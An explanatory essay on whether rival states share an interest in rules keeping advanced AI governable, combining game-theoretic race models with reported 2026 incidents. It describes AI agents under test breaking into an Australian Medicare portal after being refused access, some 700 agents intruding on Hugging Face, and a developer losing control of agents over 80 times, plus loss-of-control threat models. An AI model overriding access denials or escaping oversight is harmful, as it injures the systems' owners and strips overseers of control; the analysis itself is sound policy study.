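# Do states share an interest in international rules that keep advanced AI governable, and can trade in services serve as the model?

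## What does it mean to keep advanced AI governable, and what counts as a shared interest?

A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people almost everywhere use them. Each government can regulate what happens on its own territory, but it has much less control over a system that a foreign company trains abroad and sells over the internet. Proposals for international rules multiplied after spring 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of OpenAI then suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful systems, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea.

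One argument for international rules on advanced AI has two steps. The first is that states, including rivals, have a common interest in keeping advanced AI under government control, because unregulated competition harms all of them. The second is that AI services that cross borders could be regulated like other traded services, where suppliers must meet the rules to get access to a market. The argument's strength depends a good deal on what "under government control" and "common interest" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

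### Four abilities

Advanced AI is governable if governments can, in practice, know what AI systems do, set conditions on them, stop them, and hold someone answerable for them. A statute that nobody can apply does not make AI more governable. Governability also does not require strict rules, since a government with all four abilities may decide to regulate very little.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, has a similar idea, the option to restrain, which means that major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development at the frontier was unacceptably risky. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.) Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly concerned with stopping development. He concedes that the measures he wants, such as limits on the computing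 power used in training, matter less to a government that relies on legal liability or company reporting.

An incident in Australia shows how a government can lack the ability to know what an AI system has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, was researching public medical spending. When a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, denied it some information, it broke in. Documents tabled in parliament, set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), date the breach to 19 June. OpenAI had logged it by 12 August and emailed the agency about it on 10 September. The email went to a department's generic address, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), and ministers were not confident that they knew what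 the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing twelve days later. The harm was slight because the files held aggregate data and no personal records. But Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing for nearly twelve weeks, and the government then depended on the company for what it learned.

Australia had also set no condition that would have forced the company to write sooner, or at all. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion. A parliament can close that gap, and the government plans to introduce a legal duty to notify in 2027, along with a regulator. Both companies said they would welcome such a duty.

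Open-weight models are harder to govern because users can remove safeguards that the law requires developers to build in. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. A government can require the developer to train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the developer can comply in good faith. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experts from more than 30 countries, explains that users can then remove the refusals with some further training.

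Whether anyone can stop a system also depends on where its weights are. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. It could do this because users reached the models only through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and no government, including China's, can now withdraw it. A hosting site can take down its own copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. R1 did not cause a catastrophe, but a dangerous model released the same way would be just as hard to recall.

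According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a single cluster of a few chips, and the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The best time to stop such a model is therefore before anyone trains it. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

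As for holding someone answerable, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By November he called the breach minor, and the company was expected to face no consequences, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Officials are now considering new offences for future cases, including failure to prevent such conduct. In the Australian case, everyone at least knew whose agent it was. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

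States hold these abilities very unequally. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that two countries have roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems. American export controls could take a model out of service, while Australia had to wait for an email. A state that hosts no major developer can get some of the four abilities only through an agreement with states that have them, or through whatever leverage its market gives it.

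The armed forces use "governable" in a narrower sense. The US Defense Department made it one of its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, committing to design systems so that it could detect unintended consequences and "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This definition covers an operator's control over its own system, while the wider one covers a government's control over all the systems that other people operate. If a company had a flawless off switch but never told any government that it had needed to use it, its system would meet the military definition but not the wider one. The off switch is still necessary, because an order to stop is worth little if the company cannot carry it out.

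### Costs and benefits that cross borders

An externality is a harm or benefit that someone's choice imposes on others, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, and so have limited reason to spend on reducing them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to states. If a model helps someone design a toxic chemical or a cyberweapon, the damage may occur far from the country whose laws let the developer release it. The paper concludes that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can reach foreign AI products and because accidents and misuse spill over borders.

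A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. The eradication of smallpox is one, since every country benefits, even those that contributed nothing. The problem with public goods is that each country would therefore like the others to pay. Not every cross-border harm from AI involves a public good. In the Medicare breach, an American company's agent harmed one identifiable government, and an agreement between two countries might have dealt with it.

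Protection against a catastrophic model is different because it covers everyone or no one. It may also depend on the least careful state rather than the average one. Barnett holds that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten the whole world whichever jurisdiction it came from. If he is right, strict regulation in twenty states gives little protection when a twenty-first is lax.

Rules can also differ in who may join them. Multilateral rules are open to states in general, bilateral rules bind two states, and "minilateral" rules bind a small, selected group. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, AI will need a mixture, because some matters warrant a body with universal membership, such as the UN, while others may be manageable only among countries that share values, have the relevant AI capabilities or can move quickly. Barnett would start with the United States and China and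 have each bring in its allies.

A small group of countries can agree faster and on more, but it is vulnerable to regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a country with weaker rules and continues to serve customers elsewhere. One way to address this is to include more countries and agree on less. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that he proposed narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

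### Common danger, common gain, reason to obey

At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, called for international cooperation, saying that the risks of frontier AI are global and that individual countries cannot contain them. Earlier in the year, he had described an international agreement as being in every country's rational interest, in remarks that appear in Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Appeals like these involve three separate claims, namely that states face the same danger, that all of them would gain from a common rule, and that each has reason to obey the rule once it exists. Showing that the danger is common does not establish the other two claims.

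Suppose two states each stand to lose 10 units if AI developers go unregulated. A proposed rule requires long safety tests before release. If one state obeys the rule, each state's expected loss falls to 5. If both obey, it falls to zero.

Suppose first that obeying the rule costs one state 12, because it has a large AI industry, and costs the other 1. The rule saves each state 10, so the industrial state ends up 2 worse off than with no rule, and its neighbour 9 better off. They face the same danger but have no common gain from this rule. If the rule were amended so that the neighbour paid the industrial state an amount between 2 and 9, both would come out ahead. Whether states have a common gain therefore depends on the particular rule, including who pays for it.

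Now suppose that each state loses 6 by obeying. If both obey, each saves 10 and loses 6, so they share a gain: each is 4 better off than if neither obeyed. But if only one obeys, the other saves 5 and loses nothing, which leaves it 5 better off. The one that obeys saves 5 and loses 6, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had disobeyed too. Each state therefore does better by disobeying, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

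The result depends on how the danger works. If the loss disappears when both states obey but doesn't shrink at all when only one does, then cheating on an obedient partner brings 0 instead of 4. Each state then has reason to obey as long as it trusts the other to, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

For the two-step argument, a shared interest is the common gain, meaning that each state judges itself better off if all follow the rule than if none does. A government that expects AI to be a modest technology will see little to gain from costly rules, even if it is mistaken. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as beginning to agree about the worst risks, but adds that India and many poorer countries care more about who gets access to frontier models, and on what terms. Chatham House, the London policy institute,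 found radical disagreement among states over how important AI will be. Governments therefore perceive even the common danger unevenly, and India might not see a gain in a rule that offered it safety without access.

Ho and colleagues write only that the safety of advanced systems "could be a shared interest of major powers". They are more definite about the obstacles: the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it adequately, and opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. Barnett expects states to accept long restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), also at Chatham House, argue that international governance has so far broken down at this point. They blame the political economy of AI, which they think makes coordination close to impossible, rather than a lack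 of foresight. Their diagnosis fits the second numerical case fairly well, since governments there can see the danger, and might even want the rule, but lack enough reason to go first.

Trade is proposed as a model because it seems to supply the missing reason to obey. Rivals already share trade rules. The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose treaty on services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, dates from 1995. Companies also sell much of their AI as a service over networks. The customer types into an app, or the customer's software sends requests through a programming interface, while the model stays on machines that the supplier controls. A country that buys such a service can in principle close its market to suppliers that refuse to meet a safety rule. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 1 by disobeying, whatever the other does,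 so any penalty larger than 1 would give both states reason to obey. Advocates of the trade model hope that losing foreign customers would be such a penalty.

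## What would every state lose if advanced AI escaped government control?

The threat of losing foreign customers is useful only if there is a rule that states want to see enforced. The argument that even rivals should want one has four premises:

1. AI that governments cannot control will do serious harm across borders.
2. No state can protect itself from that harm alone.
3. Common rules would reduce the harm.
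4. The rules would cost each state less than the harm they prevent.

If all four are true, states have a shared interest in the rules. The fourth is the hardest to show, because it has to be true of each state separately.

### How harm crosses a border

AI agents sometimes cause harm by acting outside their developer's control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a lawsuit by the state of California described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no sign that they altered any public model. The company had to rebuild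 machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs.

The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June was taking part in an internal test, according to *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (ITPro). The portal was one of at least four Australian government websites breached, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (TimesLIVE, 2026).

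Neither breach did serious harm, so they support the first premise only in part. But they show that a company can intrude on a foreign government unintentionally and without selling it anything. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company responded that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. If that is right, the danger extends beyond one careless firm.

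Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for a worse case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The 2026 incidents were not of this kind, because OpenAI regained control of its agents. If a system did escape control in this way, every government would lose the ability to stop it, whether it had built, bought or banned the system.

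Criminals and terrorists can also use a model to attack people in another country. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An engineered epidemic would threaten every state. Cyberattacks are less clearly a shared danger, because groups associated with governments carry out some of them, and a government that benefits from an attack has less reason to want to prevent it.

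Failures can spread, too, because many countries depend on the same few models. The United States produced just under two-thirds of the notable models of 2024 and China about a quarter, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. A handful of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can appear in many places at once. Changing supplier may not help much, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Something similar happened with ordinary software in October, when researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language and several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

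Regulatory arbitrage can harm a state indirectly, by undoing the protection it thought it had. Suppose a country requires six months of safety tests before a company releases a model, and a developer moves the work to a country that requires none. The first country loses the jobs and tax revenue, but its people still face the same risk. Its officials also know less about the model, because the developer no longer answers to them. Other countries may see this and decide not to adopt such a rule.

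How often this happens is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues list arbitrage among the problems that are harder to address without strong international coordination, but they describe the mechanism without counting cases. California is a reason to doubt that AI companies move easily. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital, and its attorney general still sued OpenAI.

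Unequal rules can have a similar effect even when nobody moves. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that American restrictions on the release of frontier models exempt Chinese open-weight models. These models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do.

### What the two governments could not do

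Australia lacked all four abilities in the Medicare case. It did not know about the breach, had set no condition on how OpenAI tested its agents, and could not have ordered the company to halt the test. It has also held no one answerable. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also says that the agent broke no current law. ITPro notes that Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions. The difficulty may be that no person intended this one.

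Australia caused some of the delay itself. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check, according to documents that Information Age describes. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally informed the government.

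The July case is quite different because the United States had authority over both Hugging Face and the developer, OpenAI, yet it too learned late. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July but could not say which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July, according to the chronology in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). By then the breach had been over for more than a week.

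American officials had also set few conditions on this kind of activity. The restrictions that the Center for American Progress describes apply to the release of models, but the model mainly responsible for the July breach was one OpenAI used only internally. Hugging Face's own staff, not officials, removed the agents.

The United States does have more ways to hold the company accountable. California wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and, like each of the other defendants, pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. The complaint also cites the intrusions into Australian government websites, so a San Francisco court may examine an injury to Australia that Australian police have not investigated.

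Australia's main problem was that the company and its computers were abroad. The American problem was largely that nobody had yet written the rules, which Congress or a state legislature could do without consulting any other country.

### Protection without an agreement

The second premise is too strong, because good domestic defences help. Hugging Face detected the intruders, removed them and published an account of the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything. Australia's Medicare agency confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days of OpenAI's email and was already repairing it. Better security in June might have kept the agent out.

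Defence is getting harder, though. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after its discovery and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. Few government departments can repair their systems that quickly. The Medicare agency has a security centre that operates around the clock, which is more than most countries have, and the agent still went unnoticed for twelve weeks.

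A state that closes its market to a developer it does not trust can still be harmed by that developer's AI. Neither victim was harmed by a product it had bought. If Australia had banned every OpenAI service in May, an OpenAI agent in an American data centre could still have reached a public website in Canberra. Acting alone, Australia could not influence the test itself.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A state can reduce its exposure alone, but it cannot control a source of danger in another country. This is true even of the strongest states, since the United States and China could each do a great deal about their own developers but not much about each other's.

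### Would common rules have helped?

Australia most obviously lacked a rule requiring AI companies to report incidents. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, and said that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE. If the duty now planned for AI companies had the same deadline and had already applied to OpenAI everywhere, the company would have had to report the incident by 15 August.

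A 72-hour reporting rule would have saved 26 days out of 83. For the first 54 days OpenAI did not know, or at least had not recorded, what its agent had done, so a duty to report would not have helped. In the Hugging Face case the company told the victim within a day of noticing, so the rule would have changed nothing. A duty to monitor agents during tests could have made a larger difference in both cases, but it would cost more and be harder for a foreign government to check.

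Some rules might hinder victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It says this is not an argument against safeguards. But an international rule barring the release of capable open-weight models would have denied it that model, unless the rule gave investigators some other form of access.

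Many international rules on AI already exist, but they have not done much. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes a patchwork of standards, resolutions and principles that are too narrow, exclude too many countries or have no means of enforcement, and argues that this patchwork can itself make cross-border harm worse. The third premise is therefore plausible for particular rules, such as one on monitoring tests, but weak for international rules in general.

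### Who would pay

Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of coordination as well as its benefits. International rules limit what a state may decide for itself, and they can be slow to negotiate when countries want different things. They also reduce experimentation. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, and India has non-binding guidelines that build on its existing laws. If both had to adopt one system now, nobody would learn which approach worked better, and a mistake in the common rule would affect every country that had adopted it. Bengio and colleagues leave open where coordination is needed and in what form, and they do not conclude that it always outweighs these drawbacks.

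A simple calculation shows how much depends on beliefs about the risk. A safety rule is worth having for a state if

(reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe) × (loss if it happens) > (yearly cost of the rule).

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost any state half of a year's national income, and that an international rule to prevent one would cost states different amounts. A state that hosts AI developers would lose 0.5% of national income a year because the rule slows its AI industry, while a state that only buys AI would lose 0.05%. The host would gain overall if the rule lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and the buyer would gain if the reduction were more than 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of half a point would therefore leave the buyer better off and the host worse off. Nobody knows the real figures, and two governments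 facing the same costs could disagree about the rule because one thinks a catastrophe is less likely.

California shows how large a host's stake can be. AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. A host also has the most control over what its developers do, so it may feel less need for an agreement.

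A government does not control its rival's developers. The Center for American Progress argues that this gives China's leaders a selfish reason to cooperate. In its view, they probably believe they control their own laboratories, and so have more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. Nationwide disorder caused by such a model could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Center, which wants the two governments to talk, is inferring what Beijing thinks, but its argument does not require either side to trust the other or care about its welfare.

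A country that depends on foreign models loses less by slowing them down, but it faces foreign pressure if it acts alone. TimesLIVE reports that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news have already angered the Trump administration, and AI rules could add to the strain. If thirty countries had the same rule, Washington would find it harder to single one out. Australia also has some leverage, since OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in proposed data centres that await government clearance.

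Such a country also has to fear control by another country's government. When American export controls took Anthropic's two models out of service, customers in other countries had no say in it. To Washington, the episode showed that advanced AI was governable, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of those models might have seen it as a supply failure.

Countries where few people use AI have less to lose from a fault in a popular model. Bengio and colleagues put adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An engineered epidemic would threaten low-adoption countries as much as any others, and a stray AI agent might threaten them more if they have few people to look for one.

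A poorer country's more immediate complaints may be about access to AI and about systems built for other people. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on data from patients in high-income countries and misdiagnose patients in poorer ones. A treaty on runaway AI would not fix that. If it also delayed useful models, or required inspectors the country could not afford, the government could reasonably decide that it had little to gain.

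The fourth premise is therefore not true of all rules on advanced AI. Rules that place only a light burden on states may satisfy it for nearly every state. More burdensome rules probably satisfy it only if hosts think the danger is large or other countries compensate them, for example with payments or better market access.

### Can rules keep to the common danger?

States want things from AI that they can get only at one another's expense, such as military superiority or a larger share of the world market. They also disagree about how governments may use AI at home. The Center for American Progress notes that China is the leading exporter of surveillance equipment. Rules that helped governments keep AI under control would also help repressive governments, so a democracy might hesitate to sign them. On this view, the shared danger of losing control of AI is real but small compared with these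 conflicts.

Judit Bayer, a legal scholar at the Budapest Business School, argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025) that countries will not agree about freedoms or the protection of workers. She therefore proposes that a first treaty deal only with "level zero", her term for the risk that an AI system escapes control and threatens civilisation. The treaty would set up monitoring for dangerous systems, some basic safety requirements and a procedure for crises. It would not mention human rights, and members could add optional agreements later.

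As evidence that this can work, Bayer cites bodies such as the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. She says they cooperate better because they do not discuss values. The comparison only partly supports her argument, because the incentives to comply differ. Companies that agree on a standard for wireless networks usually want to follow it, since a device that ignores it will not connect to anything, whereas a developer that skips a safety test can release its product sooner.

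States must also decide what belongs at level zero. Before the autumn talks with Washington, Chinese state television asked for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to make a narrow definition of such threats one of the first things they negotiate, but acknowledges that "loss of control" has many meanings in China and that either side can always find a reason to reject a definition. Some capabilities are both safety risks and military assets, however the line is drawn. An agent that can break into a foreign company's servers is a safety problem if it does so without orders and a weapon if an army orders it to, so inspectors who test for the safety problem will also learn about the military capability.

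Some measures do seem to fall within the interest that states share. The Center for American Progress suggests setting up an emergency line between the American and Chinese governments and openly publishing research on how to keep AI under control. It thinks the United States might want to publish its research even if China did not reciprocate, since Chinese developers who used it would be less likely to lose control of their own models. If so, publication hardly needs enforcing, because a state gains from it whatever its rival does.

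Slowing development until safety methods catch up is much harder to confine in this way. Even if safety is the only purpose, a country that slows down loses some of its lead, and how much it loses depends on whether its competitors slow down too.

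## Does unregulated competition leave every competitor worse off?

A simple game with two states helps show when racing to develop AI is worthwhile and when it leaves both worse off than they could have been. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

### Two states that can race or hold back

Each of two states either races, developing AI as fast as it can, or holds back, keeping to a common safety rule. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage, A, such as military superiority, and the other loses the same amount. Racing also endangers both states. The expected damage to each is D1 if one races and D2 if both do.

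| A state's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −A − D1 |
| It races | A − D1 | −D2 |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it gets A − D1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better when A is larger than D1. If it expects its rival to race, it gets −D2 by racing and −A − D1 by holding back, so racing is better when A is larger than D2 − D1, the extra damage a second racer causes.

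| | A | D1 | D2 | Lone racer | State left behind | Each state, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 4 | 7 | +6 | −14 | −7 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 12 | 20 | −2 | −22 | −20 |
| Restraint always better | 10 | 12 | 25 | −2 | −22 | −25 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and end up at −7, when they could have had 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back offers little assurance, because a state gains 6 by breaking it. To deter a state from cheating on an obedient partner, the penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating, A − D1. A government that expects to win more would therefore need to have more foreign trade at risk to be deterred.

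Dasdan argues in a working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), that AI development does have this structure, and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. His evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But states already at war have an unusually strong reason to want an advantage, so the example is weak evidence about states at peace.

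In the stag hunt, each state holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is −22(1 − p) from holding back and −2p − 20(1 − p) from racing. These are equal when p is one half, and holding back is better when p is higher.

The last case is the same as the stag hunt except that D2 is 25 instead of 20. Here, a state that joins the race adds 13 units of damage to avoid losing 10, so it does better to hold back even if its rival races. Neither state needs a treaty, as long as both governments see the payoffs correctly.

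The competition could also be a game of chicken. If A is 10, D1 is 4 and D2 is 20, each state wants to race if the other holds back but not if the other races. Each then tries to convince the other that it has already committed to racing.

In all these cases a mutual race leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint, but only because D2 is positive and the same for both. D2 is the damage net of any benefits from faster AI, such as new medicines and higher incomes. A government that expected those benefits to exceed the damage would put D2 below zero. It would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and would see no gain in a rule that slowed AI down. The game also has only one round, whereas real states can punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier.

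### A leader that expects to win

If one state is ahead, it expects to gain B in a mutual race, and the laggard expects to lose B. The leader then gets B − D2 and the laggard gets −B − D2. With A = 10, D1 = 4, D2 = 5 and B = 6, the leader gets +1 and the laggard gets −11. The leader prefers the race to joint restraint, which would give it 0, so the two no longer share an interest in joint restraint. The laggard races too, because dropping out would leave it at −14.

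The size of B depends on how confident a government is. If winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10, a government that puts its chance of winning at 80% has a B of 6. Two rival governments can both believe they have an 80% chance, though at most one can be right. Each would then expect to gain 1 from a race that costs them 5 each on average, and each would sincerely deny any interest in restraint.

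The two states might still strike a bargain. Joint restraint would raise the laggard's payoff by 11 and lower the leader's by 1, so the laggard could offer the leader a payment between 1 and 11. Or the leader could pay the laggard to drop out. Before any payment, the leader would then get 6 instead of 1 and the laggard −14 instead of −11, so a payment between 3 and 5 would benefit both. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact of roughly this sort, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. It may serve other countries poorly, because one state is still racing and the danger to them remains.

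### Racing by cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a contest in which teams trade safety for speed. Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than skimping on safety can.

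A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. Lowering safety also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n when n teams are equally placed. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en. Otherwise, the teams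 choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) in the first case and zero in the second.

More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. When each team knows only its own, the weaker ones take the bigger risks. When capabilities are public, the top team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

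| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and a larger µ both reduce the risk. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

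In all three versions the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams gain nothing from the extra danger they create. In the table's top row, with no information, each team can expect a payoff of 0.5 if both take full precautions but only 0.25 in the equilibrium. This is strong theoretical support for a shared interest in safety rules, even for the leader, who would win with or without them. A laggard that knows it is behind and has an enmity of 1 is an exception. It gets 0 whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster, so it gains nothing from a safety rule.

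The model supports a rule about precautions more than a rule about pausing, because its teams can neither decide to stop nor increase their capability by working harder.

AI companies behave somewhat like these teams. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND, the American research organisation, Miles Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. He adds that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that better testing procedures may explain part of the change.

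The finding about information complicates arms control, since inspectors would tell rivals how close they are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reach a more mixed result. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, the race is less dangerous when information is public than when it is private, unless a small lead greatly affects who wins.

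### When the laggard catches up

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds time to the problem by having two states learn about a technology in stages. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives each state −1. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. States have a reason to wait because one that reaches the final stage of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

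Stafford and colleagues find that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the states are and how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If hostility is moderate or the technology is poor, closing the gap raises the risk. While the laggard is behind, it waits, because deploying unsafe technology is not worth the risk. Once it catches up, both states have a good enough chance of winning to deploy something that is not fully safe. At very low hostility, both states wait until the technology is safe.

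If the states are very hostile and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys the best version it can build while it is still behind, despite the risk. In one numerical example, a state has an 11% risk of causing a disaster if it deploys its best version and a 1% risk if it deploys one level below that. A laggard that catches up can therefore match its old performance at a much lower risk. In this situation, closing the gap makes both states safer. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only for certain ranges of these risks, though their calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

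Safety research can also backfire in their model. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would thus increase the overall chance of a disaster, because the states would no longer be afraid to use the technology.

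This weakens the case for publishing all research on how to control AI, which had seemed to be in a state's interest whatever its rival did. Such research makes everyone safer if rivals are already deploying their riskiest systems, but if fear is holding them back, a partial advance may tempt them to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially. They are also wary of other countries trying to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and think reducing hostility may be more effective. In their model, reducing hostility never raises the risk.

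### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

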